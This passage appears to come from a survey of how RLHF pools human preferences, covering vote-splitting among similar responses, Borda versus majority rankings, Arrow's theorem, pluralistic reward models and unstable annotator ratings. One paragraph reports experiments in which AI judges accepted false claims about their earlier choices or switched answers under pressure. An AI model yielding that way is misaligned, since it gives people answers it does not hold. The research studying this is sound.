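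Red is arguably a reasonable compromise, since two voters rank blue last and nobody ranks red last. Letting the answer depend on whether green is in the dataset is harder to defend, because the responses in an RLHF dataset are often just whatever the language model produced.

### What comparing only pairs protects

Standard RLHF can be defended on the grounds that its annotators see only two responses at a time, and Xu and colleagues accept that the flaw is not pronounced in this case. Luce's condition compares choices from different sets that share at least two options, but two different pairs share at most one. Purely pairwise data therefore cannot violate the condition, and there is no third response to split the vote.

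This protection no longer applies when annotators choose from longer lists. Xu and colleagues give the example of customer service staff who choose one of several suggested messages, and whose choices are later used as training data. The table shows how the method of collecting and fitting the data affects the scores in the earlier example, where 60% of annotators want a warm reply. Every row except the first uses a query with two warm replies and one blunt one.

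| What annotators do | How developers fit the scores | Warm reply's lead over the blunt one |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between one warm and one blunt reply | Bradley-Terry model | 0.41 |
| Pick the best of three | Luce's rule | −0.29 |
| Pick the best of three | Bradley-Terry model, with the winner paired against each loser | −0.29 |
| Rank all three | Bradley-Terry model, with the ranking split into all its pairs | 0.41 |
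| Rank all three | Luce's rule, applied to first place and then to second | 0.69 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting a choice from a longer list into several pairwise choices might help, but pairing the winner with each loser gives the same wrong answer as before. When an annotator picks one warm reply, the data do not record that this person also prefers the other warm reply to the blunt one. A full ranking supplies the missing comparison, and splitting it into pairs recovers the correct lead. Fitting Luce's rule directly to the rankings gets the order right but exaggerates the lead.

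Splitting a ranking into pairs cannot help if the other options changed how the annotator judged each response. *DeepHalo* (2026) describes the decoy effect, in which adding an option clearly inferior to an existing one makes the existing one more attractive. In the similarity effect, as in the bus example, a new option takes choices mainly from the one it resembles.

The other options also affect AI judges' preferences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), two Llama 3 models judged sets of three responses. Replacing one response reversed the judge's preference between the other two in 7% to 11% of cases when the replaced response came last, and in 14% to 17% when it came first. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested an AI model that sorts text into categories. Adding a near-copy of an existing category changed the model's top choice for 15% of bank customers'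 messages, compared with 5% to 6% for other additions. A category similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer, which is the similarity effect rather than the decoy effect. Developers who replace human annotators with AI judges therefore also have reason to show two responses at a time.

Comparing only pairs also does not prevent the problem that Maura-Rivero and colleagues found, because all their data were pairs. Near-duplicate options can cause a similar problem. If their dataset contained a second green option identical to the first, red would win 12 of 15 votes and blue 9 of 15. Red's lead in average win rate would double from 10 to 20 percentage points, without any new information about the voters.

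In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard way of fitting scores is vulnerable to near-duplicates. They also demonstrate this with descriptions of Paris, using GPT-4o-mini to simulate three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model originally gave descriptions about romance the highest average score, but after they added near-duplicates to the data, it scored descriptions about art highest.

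Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others. Each response's weight is the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other response in the dataset, so near-duplicates divide a single share between them. With these weights, the scores for the three topics barely changed when the researchers added the duplicates. In the colour example, weighting would cancel the effect of the second green, but red would still beat blue because of the first green. Developers must also decide how to measure similarity and what counts as a possible response. The researchers do not settle how common harmful near-duplicates are in real datasets, and they note that ordinary descriptions of Paris might not divide as neatly into topics.

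## One reward function for many people

Developers usually pool comparisons from many annotators and fit one reward model to all of them. The model's only inputs are the prompt and the response, so it gives a warm reply to a nervous presenter the same score whether the presenter wants comfort or instructions.

### Measuring a quantity or counting votes

Pooling annotators' judgments makes sense if they are like repeated readings of an instrument. A surveyor who measures a field 100 times gets slightly different lengths, treats the differences as error, and takes the average, which is typically ten times as accurate as one reading. The equivalent assumption in annotation is that each response has one true quality, which each annotator perceives with some error. If every annotator independently picks the better of two responses 60% of the time, a majority vote among 25 of them picks it about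 85% of the time.

Social choice theory, which studies how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions, treats disagreement as a real difference in preferences rather than as error. If 60% of residents want a park and 40% want a car park, neither group is mistaken. Surveying more residents gives a more precise estimate of the split, but someone still has to choose a rule for deciding between the two.

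Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, questions whether the measurement view suits RLHF. Micha argues that random utility models imply a shared truth that people observe with noise, whereas people judging an AI system can legitimately differ in their values and priorities. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for some lasting differences between people, since Sun and colleagues derive it from annotators' fixed biases, but it does not allow for some responses dividing opinion more than others.

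### A majority favourite that comes second

Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often the response in each row beats the one in each column.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
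| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

A beats both B and C by majority vote, so voting theorists call it a Condorcet winner. B has a higher average win rate, or Borda count, than A because everyone prefers B to C. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair ranks B first. It predicts that B beats A 63% of the time, but the true figure is 45%.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that under certain conditions the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, which is each response's total wins against the others. The best fit predicts as many wins for each response as that response has in the data. If B's score is higher than A's, B's predicted win rate is higher against any given opponent, so B has more predicted wins in total and therefore more actual wins.

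The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs sampled uniformly at random, and a separate, unrestricted score for each response. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a unique best fit. Real reward models compute scores from text and learn from limited data, so their rankings can differ from the Borda order.

Uneven sampling changes the result because each opponent counts in proportion to how often it appears. If A and B are equally common in the example, B comes first whenever C makes up more than 10% of the responses. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO behaves the same way. In one of its examples, increasing a third response's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data.

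Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that, under the Borda count, annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% who favour A falsely ranked C above B, B's Borda count would drop to 0.45 and A would come first.

### Average win rate and average benefit

A developer might instead want the response that benefits people most on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues study when the two goals agree. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. Annotators resemble repeated readings when hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response. In that case, under a mild condition on the noise's shape, ranking by Borda count gives the same order as ranking by average benefit.

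The orders can differ when some people have much more at stake than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that reading about it makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit and the other 20% better off by 10 units. Users gain 1.2 units on average, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving the information out.

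No method can correct this from anonymous comparisons alone, because everyone would make the same choices even if the low-income students gained only 2 units, in which case the average user would lose 0.4 units.

The Borda count in effect replaces each person's benefit from a response with the response's percentile in that person's own ranking. When most responses are of middling value to a person, this gives less weight to extreme benefits and harms than an average would. *The Sign Estimator* similarly criticises the standard fit for giving weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. Underweighting strong preferences hurts the low-income students, but it also limits the influence of a small group with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous.

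Shirali and colleagues argue that a policy that has to serve everyone should maximize average reward. Adding ten points to every reward in one group doesn't change that group's choices or which response has the highest average reward, but it can change which response has the highest minimum reward across groups. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted averages avoid this kind of ambiguity, and they see little justification for weighting people unequally.

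They illustrate the difference with three equally large groups who judge summaries. The first gives long summaries 4 points, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second swaps the scores for long and short ones, and the third gives medium summaries 1 point and the others 0. Across the groups, long and short summaries each average 1.33 points, and medium ones average 1. But if everyone chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule, medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the others, so DPO ranks them first. The margin is tiny, but the example shows that the Borda count can favour a response that no group likes strongly.

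### What the voting axioms require

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two axioms from social choice theory to reward models. Under Pareto optimality, if everyone prefers one response to another, the group ranking must place that response higher. Under pairwise majority consistency, if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the method must return that ranking. In the three-response example, the majority ranking is A, B, C, but the Bradley-Terry fit gives B, A, C, so it fails pairwise majority consistency.

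The Bradley-Terry fit satisfies Pareto optimality when each response can take any score and every pair is compared equally often. Ge and colleagues prove that the fit can violate Pareto optimality when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features.

Suppose that responses differ only in detail and warmth. For 60% of annotators, a unit of detail is worth 1 point and a unit of warmth 2. For the other 40%, detail is worth −2 and warmth 1. Developers collect comparisons of three responses, whose amounts of detail and warmth are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The larger group ranks them in that order and the smaller group in reverse. The single reward function that best fits these comparisons gives detail a weight of 0.27 and warmth a weight of zero, although everyone likes warmth. The reward model would therefore rate an extra unit of detail above an extra unit of warmth, even though every annotator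 prefers the warmth. Adding a few comparisons that show this preference would not be enough to reverse the result.

Ge and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of convex loss functions, such failures can occur even when every annotator ranks every response. Their theorem treats the features as fixed, but developers often train the whole network, which may let it fit unanimous preferences better. They also design a rule that satisfies both axioms. It adapts the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others each one beats by majority vote, and requires Pareto optimality.

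Arrow's theorem limits what any replacement can achieve. With three or more options, no rule turns every possible set of individual rankings into a transitive group ranking and satisfies both Pareto optimality and Arrow's version of IIA, unless one person's ranking always decides the outcome. The Borda count and the Copeland rule both fail this IIA condition. Violating an axiom is therefore a reason to reject RLHF only if the axiom matters for the task and a practical alternative satisfies it. Failing Pareto optimality is harder to excuse, because every standard voting method satisfies it when the options can be ranked freely.

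### Majority cycles among consistent people

Pooling preferences can also create a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. If three equal groups each always held one of the adviser's three rankings from the earlier meeting-place example (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B), a majority would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that such cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, provided at least three annotators rank them all. The proof assumes that the annotators' rankings are random draws from a probability distribution, in which some rankings can be more likely than others.

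In the simplest case, where every ranking is equally likely, three annotators produce a majority cycle on a given set of three responses with probability 1/18. Twenty responses contain 1,140 such sets, so about 63 would form cycles on average. As the number of responses grows, the chance that one response beats all the others falls towards zero. With three annotators, it falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses.

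These results are for a random model, and real annotators probably agree more often, especially about bad answers. A single cycle, even among three nearly equal responses out of hundreds, also prevents a reward model from representing every majority preference. The theorem therefore shows that perfect representation is unlikely under the random model, but not that the errors would be large or common.

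### What pairwise choices hide

Pooled comparisons don't reveal which groups of annotators produced them. Each population in this table splits evenly on every pair, so unlimited pairwise data could not distinguish them:

| Population | First choice among all three |
|---|---|
| Half rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A | A 50%, C 50% |
| Half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B | B 50%, C 50% |
| Everyone chooses at random | A, B and C a third each |

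Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that one pairwise choice per person cannot identify the distribution of tastes, even with infinitely many people. If half of a population has exactly the opposite tastes to the other half, every pair splits evenly, whatever those tastes are, so pairwise choices cannot distinguish two such populations with different tastes. Asking each person to pick the best of three options does distinguish them.

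A theorem from econometrics shows that choices among three or more responses identify the distribution of people's tastes. It assumes that people choose by the logit model, that their rewards are weighted sums of known features, that those features vary enough, and that the responses people see are unrelated to their tastes.

Developers could instead collect many pairwise choices from each person. But they would need at least as many varied comparisons as there are features, and each person would have to judge each pair repeatedly for developers to estimate the choice probabilities. An embedding of 1,000 numbers would require at least 1,000 different pairs per person.

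When annotators choose the best of three responses, two similar responses can split the vote, as in the earlier example with two warm replies. If annotators rank all the responses, developers can use the full rankings to look for types of annotator, and split each ranking into pairs when fitting a single reward model.

Even for one pair, an even split may reflect wavering or lasting differences, which repeated judgements can separate, as explained earlier. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a third possibility, that annotators consider the responses equal and pick one only because the interface requires it. They also give a formula for the lasting part of the disagreement:

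lasting disagreement = 2 × (disagreement between different annotators − disagreement between one annotator's two answers)

In the 55–45 split between A and B, two different annotators disagree 49.5% of the time. If their preferences are fixed, nobody changes their answer when asked again, and lasting disagreement is 0.99. If every choice independently has a 55% chance of being A, each annotator also changes their answer 49.5% of the time, so lasting disagreement is zero. Letting annotators abstain or declare a tie shows how often the interface otherwise forces a choice.

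Saravanan and colleagues simulated a developer who must decide whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalise the system or ask for more information. With ordinary pairwise labels, the developer's decisions were barely better than chance. The developer could choose reliably among all three only when the labels included both repeated judgements and an option to abstain. Collecting such labels for a small part of a dataset would therefore help developers decide whether averaging is justified.

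### Disagreement in real datasets

According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), disagreement can come from the data, the task or the annotators, and the important distinction for modelling is between systematic and random disagreement, because a model can learn only the systematic kind.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets that keep each annotator's judgement. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless every preference was slight or a tie. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

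The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have more than one, and these were the most common:

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
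| Choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of this disagreement seems to come from differences in taste or in how annotators understood the prompt, rather than from annotators' mistakes. Moral values account for less of it and are most likely to matter in disagreements about refusals, which were common in MultiPref but rare in HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses also contributed, because annotators could miss them or differ on how serious they were.

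The percentages are rough because three of the researchers labelled the causes of only 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed with one another moderately. The researchers also did not ask annotators to judge the same pair twice, so some apparent differences in taste may be unstable answers or different readings of "helpful".

Standard reward models scored disputed pairs of responses much like pairs on which annotators agreed. A model trained on HelpSteer2 to predict annotators' combined ratings scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points apart when they had strong opposing preferences. Reinforcement learning would therefore push the policy towards one side of a dispute almost as strongly as towards a response that everyone preferred.

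### The case for one reward

RLHF might satisfy majority criteria in practice because of how developers collect data. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) assume that exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses to a prompt. Every recorded win rate is then 0% or 100%, and the fitted scores rank responses by their number of wins. They prove that, under this assumption, reward modelling satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks a Condorcet winner (a response that beats all the others) first whenever one exists. It still fails Pareto optimality.

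This defence is weakened by the fact that each "majority" here is a single annotator's opinion. If a different randomly chosen annotator judges each of the three pairs in the 55–45 example, B comes first 45% of the time, A comes first 30%, and the labels form a cycle 25%, even though A is the population's majority choice. A reward model trained on many similar prompts would also tend to average over annotators, which brings back the Borda count.

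Developers who have several judgements of each pair can replace them with a single label for the majority choice. Xiao and colleagues prove that reward modelling then follows the Copeland rule, provided that every annotator has a complete ranking and each response's score can be set independently. The Copeland rule satisfies Pareto optimality and the majority criteria, and it puts A first in the example. But a 55% preference gets the same label as a unanimous one, so the gaps between scores no longer show how many people agree.

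One could also defend the Borda result as a compromise, as with red in the colour example, since 45% of annotators rank A last and nobody ranks B last. The defence has the same weakness here, because B's lead depends on C being in the dataset. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the Borda count has strong guarantees in ordinary voting, including Pareto optimality, but they consider it impractical for RLHF.

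Shared instructions can reduce the need for a compromise by giving annotators a narrower question. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this indirectly with Anthropic's data, in which annotators judged one set of comparisons on helpfulness and honesty and another on avoiding harm. They estimated how much of the variation in the responses' value the text alone could explain. The share was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined. A different version of their model gave lower shares of 63%, 53% and 41%, but both versions suggest that mixing criteria creates disagreement that clear instructions could avoid.

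Instructions to annotators can settle whether to penalise a factual error, but telling everyone to prefer short answers would only hide the fact that some users want long ones. A single policy has practical advantages. As Shirali and colleagues note, developers may not know which type of user they are serving, and a common standard may matter more than individual taste on questions of truth or safety.

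### Reward models that represent disagreement

Distributional reward models predict a range of scores for each response, as the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model does with its nine ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried two versions, one that predicted a mean and variance and one that gave a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. They trained both on Anthropic's combined data, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

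An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of the jailbreak prompts. The version that predicts a distribution over evenly spaced scores did so for 32.1% when the researchers used its average score, but for 13.4% when they used a cautious score near the bottom of each response's range. With the cautious score, accuracy on harmless requests was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Predicting a distribution therefore helped on the jailbreak prompts only when the researchers penalised responses whose value was in dispute.

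Distributional models fitted to anonymous pairwise choices still have to infer each response's spread from assumptions about its shape. Zhang and colleagues used more information, training on every annotator's judgement and on whether each preference was strong or slight. They tested how often the model rated a diverging pair as more divisive than a pair on which annotators agreed, where guessing would give 50%:

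| Reward model | Detecting disagreement, MultiPref | Detecting disagreement, HelpSteer2 | Predicting preferences, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 45.8% | 48.2% | 68.3% |
| Mean and variance | 61.5% | 58.2% | 68.4% |
| Probability of each rating from 1 to 5 | – | 64.8% | 65.9% |

The mean-and-variance model detected disagreement better without losing accuracy, though it was still far from reliable. Developers could use such a model to find prompts where they should collect more judgements or avoid rewarding either side.

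Mixture models group annotators and learn a separate reward or policy for each group. Chidambaram and colleagues begin with several copies of a language model, one for each group. They use each annotator's choices to estimate the probability that the annotator belongs to each group, then train each copy with more weight on its group's likely members. They repeat these two steps to improve both the groups and the policies.

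In one experiment, simulated annotators each had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites, and each made a single choice. When they chose between two responses, the best-matching policies predicted the opposing groups' preferences with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy. When they chose among three, accuracy rose to 58.4% for both groups, which is consistent with the identification theorem. Policies trained on large amounts of data with known group labels reached 76.0% and 77.3%. For the third group, ordinary DPO was more accurate than either mixture.

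A second experiment used survey data to simulate people from four countries, each making 32 pairwise choices. The mixture predicted preferences better than ordinary DPO for Britain and Pakistan, but worse for Indonesia and Mexico. Chidambaram and colleagues also combined the separate policies into one, giving more weight to groups that the combined policy served badly. Compared with ordinary DPO, this reduced the worst-off group's loss from 3.18 to 1.73 in the survey experiment and from 4.14 to 3.44 in the personality experiment.

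Shirali and colleagues show that it is hard to learn the average reward without building a separate reward model for each type of annotator. If developers have two comparisons from each annotator, they can partly correct DPO's objective. If they have a judgement from every type of annotator on every pair, they can learn the best policy directly, but only by discarding the pairs on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that no direct training loss that uses those pairs is guaranteed to reach the best policy. With separate reward models, developers can use all the data, but they have to train and store one model for each type.

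## Stable preferences that exist before the question is asked

A separate reward model for each type of annotator only helps if individual annotators have preferences for it to learn. RLHF assumes they do, as does the economic theory of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. If a shopper buys apples when they could have afforded pears, an economist concludes that the shopper prefers apples. This is reasonable because shoppers are spending their own money and know how both fruits taste. But an annotator usually sees two unfamiliar texts once and will never use either.

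*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the assumption that, for a given prompt, one response has a fixed probability of being preferred to another, and that enough labels would reveal this probability. Datasets usually don't record the annotator's state or what the annotator had recently seen, so developers cannot check whether the probability changed.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, divide the assumption into three parts: the annotator has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling many answers removes the errors. They concentrate on the first two. If r(x, c) is an annotator's answer about item x under conditions c, such as the wording, the order and the day, a stable preference implies:

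r(x, c₁) ≈ r(x, c₂) whenever c₁ and c₂ pose the same question

One answer cannot show whether this holds, and in most RLHF datasets the same person rarely judges the same item twice.

### Evidence from surveys and psychology

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions on different occasions. On several issues the answers correlated so weakly that many people seemed to be responding at random. Converse concluded that these people had no opinion but answered anyway, and he called their answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues note that later surveys got very different results when they offered "I don't know" as an option. Many annotation interfaces don't offer that option.

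The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. In a 1971 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people would choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected. People could give the same answer to each question every time, so repeating the questions would not reveal the conflict. The equivalent in RLHF would be ratings that rank responses differently from the same people's choices between them.

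Measurement invariance is the requirement that a question measure the same thing in every group that answers it. American surveys often ask people to rate themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, but in a 2024 study Hakeem Jefferson questioned whether that scale is valid for Black Americans, many of whom are unfamiliar with the terms. "Helpful" could cause a similar problem in annotation, since one person may take it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both could answer consistently, so repeating questions would not reveal the difference. To find it, developers would have to interview annotators or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

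### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four types. They illustrate them with PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbots' replies out of 100. In each of these examples, one person gave the same reply different scores on different occasions:

| Type of answer | Example and scores | Cases, out of 44 | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
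| Non-attitude: no preference exists | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: a judgement made on the spot | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: carelessness or confusion about the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
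| Genuine preference, possibly unsettled | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

To estimate how common inconsistency is, the researchers used prompt embeddings to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

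Both figures include many differences that a person with stable preferences would also produce. The PRISM search matched prompts but not replies. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical replies. In the other 70, the person had scored two different replies to the same prompt, and one reply may have been better. The researchers' robustness check supports this interpretation. In a much wider pool of PRISM pairs, 54.0% were inconsistent at a similarity threshold of 0.60 and 54.8% at 1.00. If the measure mainly captured people wavering over the same content, the rate should have fallen as the prompts became more alike.

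The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the pairs to be equivalent. In the other four, they thought one prompt was more harmful, for example because it asked for a more graphic account of animal cruelty. In roughly 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the person rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. A stricter count, which includes only gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts and gaps of more than 15 points in the direction opposite to the one expected, leaves 78 cases, or 11.6%.

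Whether two prompts are equivalent is itself debatable. Two prompts asked, in different technical language, how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and one person rated them 100 and 0. The average ratings also differed (79.6 and 64.7), so many annotators may have read the second as a milder request. Two prompts about reverse-engineering an app give better evidence that individuals' ratings are unstable, because the averages were almost equal (48.2 and 49.3) but 22% of people rated the two prompts more than 30 points apart.

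The 44 classified cases cannot show how common each type of answer is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also relied on a judgement about whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. All 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, but this largely follows from how the researchers defined the category. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same ratings.

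### From ratings to choices

RLHF usually relies on choices between two responses, and a change in ratings does not always change the choice. If an annotator rates two responses 80 and 60 one day and 60 and 40 the next, both ratings have dropped by 20 points, but the first response is still rated higher. If the ratings instead go from 70 and 66 to 66 and 70, the choice reverses, although neither rating has moved enough to count as inconsistent.

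*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a small direct test. Participants compared two replies to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to stored information about them and one without. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. If every choice had independently had an 80% chance of going one way, the expected agreement would be the same:

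0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Agreement was 73.9% when people had originally called one reply much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With so few judgements, the standard error of that difference is about 11 percentage points, so chance could explain it. The interface also had an "about the same" option, so some of the changed judgements may have been ties rather than preferences for the other reply. The researchers still considered the slight preferences too unreliable and used only the strong ones to train and test their reward model.

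### Whether inconsistency leans in one direction

If annotators' answers vary at random, the errors partly cancel when developers pool the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the errors in PluriHarms do not cancel, because less consistent annotators are also more permissive. When they split annotators at the median inconsistency, the less consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average.

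This is the gap between the two halves' mean ratings, although their abstract describes it as the shift in mean ratings caused by removing inconsistent annotators. Removing one half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

They also report that filtering out the less consistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. In an appendix, they report that verdicts changed for 17 prompts when they drew panels only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Because there is no independent record of which verdicts are correct, the reversals show that the choice of annotators matters, but not that filtering makes the labels more accurate.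 The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

The direction of the lean may also depend on how they measured inconsistency. For each person and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they calculated:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance of an equally large random set of that person's ratings

Someone who rates only one theme near the top of the scale looks consistent on this measure. Someone who rates everything near the top does not, because both variances are small and the ratio is close to 1. Suppose two annotators rate the same five prompts about animal cruelty, from mildest to most severe. The strict one gives 96, 97, 98, 99 and 100, and the lenient one gives 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. The variances are 2 and 200. If random sets of each person's ratings have a variance of 800, the strict annotator's inconsistency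 is 0.0025 and the lenient one's is 0.25, a hundred times higher. Yet both put the prompts in the same order, and each might repeat their ratings exactly if asked again.

The measure therefore counts people as inconsistent when they distinguish between prompts on the same theme, and strict annotators have less room to do so because their ratings are already near the top of the scale. This may explain some of the link between inconsistency and permissiveness. A cleaner test would repeat identical prompts and check whether the people who change their ratings are more permissive.

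A uniform lean would also not change pairwise choices, since subtracting 13 points from both options leaves the same winner. A lean would affect RLHF only if it favoured some kinds of response over others.

Demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency, so screening out particular kinds of people would not solve the problem. In the researchers' statistical model, the theme accounted for about half of the remaining variance and the individual annotator for about a ninth.

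### Annotators who defend the response they rejected

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when someone else changes their answers. The method comes from a 2005 experiment in which people chose between photographs of faces and then explained their choice. Sometimes the experimenters swapped the photographs, so that people were looking at the face they had rejected as they explained. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. Psychologists call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

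Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset. After some choices, a new page showed only the selected reply and asked for a justification. On four of the 20 trials, this page instead showed the rejected reply, under a heading that said the participant had selected it. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Language models then classified the justifications, and Wu checked the results:

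| What the justification contained | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| A statement that this was not the reply they had chosen | 9% |
| Details that matched the reply they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Details that matched the swapped reply | 21% |
| General praise that could apply to either | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by saying that people came to associate the planet Venus with the Devil. When the page showed the other reply, the participant praised it for saying that Lucifer was the brightest object after the moon and the sun.

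A person who fails to notice a swap may still have had a preference. They can choose a reply for good reasons and then forget which of two unfamiliar texts it was, especially when they can no longer see the other one. The 34.5% whose justifications matched their original choice evidently remembered something about it. Some participants may also have noticed the swap and assumed it was a technical fault, and 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation during or after the task. Wu would have needed to show participants the same pair again to find out whether their preferences were stable, and the paper lists this kind of retest as future work.

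The 21% who defended the swapped reply on its merits are stronger evidence against relying on annotators' explanations. Their reasons cannot explain why they originally chose the other reply, so a plausible written justification does not confirm that a label reflects a considered preference. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which swaps affected people's later choices of faces and their voting intentions. This suggests that telling people what they prefer can help create the preference.

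AI judges, which developers might use instead, have similar problems. Wu told 15 language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, that they had chosen the opposite response to the one they had picked. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the reasoning was removed and only the choice remained, acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu instead told models that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider, the median model switched 91.4% of the time.

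#### How many wrong labels a reward model tolerates

Wu also randomly reversed different shares of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained reward models on the results. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses for a model with 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap required reversing 32.6%. Accuracy was a poor indicator of this effect, since the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs with unaltered labels dropped by only 4.5 percentage points when 30% of the training labels were reversed.

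When labels become noisier, the Bradley-Terry model should fit smaller gaps between scores. Suppose a response would win 95% of comparisons if no labels were reversed. Reversing 16.3% of the labels lowers its win rate to 80.3% and the fitted gap from 2.94 to 1.41. For a response that would win 75%, the gap falls less, from 1.10 to 0.70. The better response keeps the higher score until half the labels are wrong, but with a KL penalty, smaller gaps move the policy less towards the better responses.

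Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps did much more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest. Annotators are probably least reliable on close pairs, but even random guessing would get about half of them right, and this test reversed them all. The swaps in the human experiment came after participants had made their choices, so the 91% figure is not an error rate for RLHF labels.

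### Replies from the standard view

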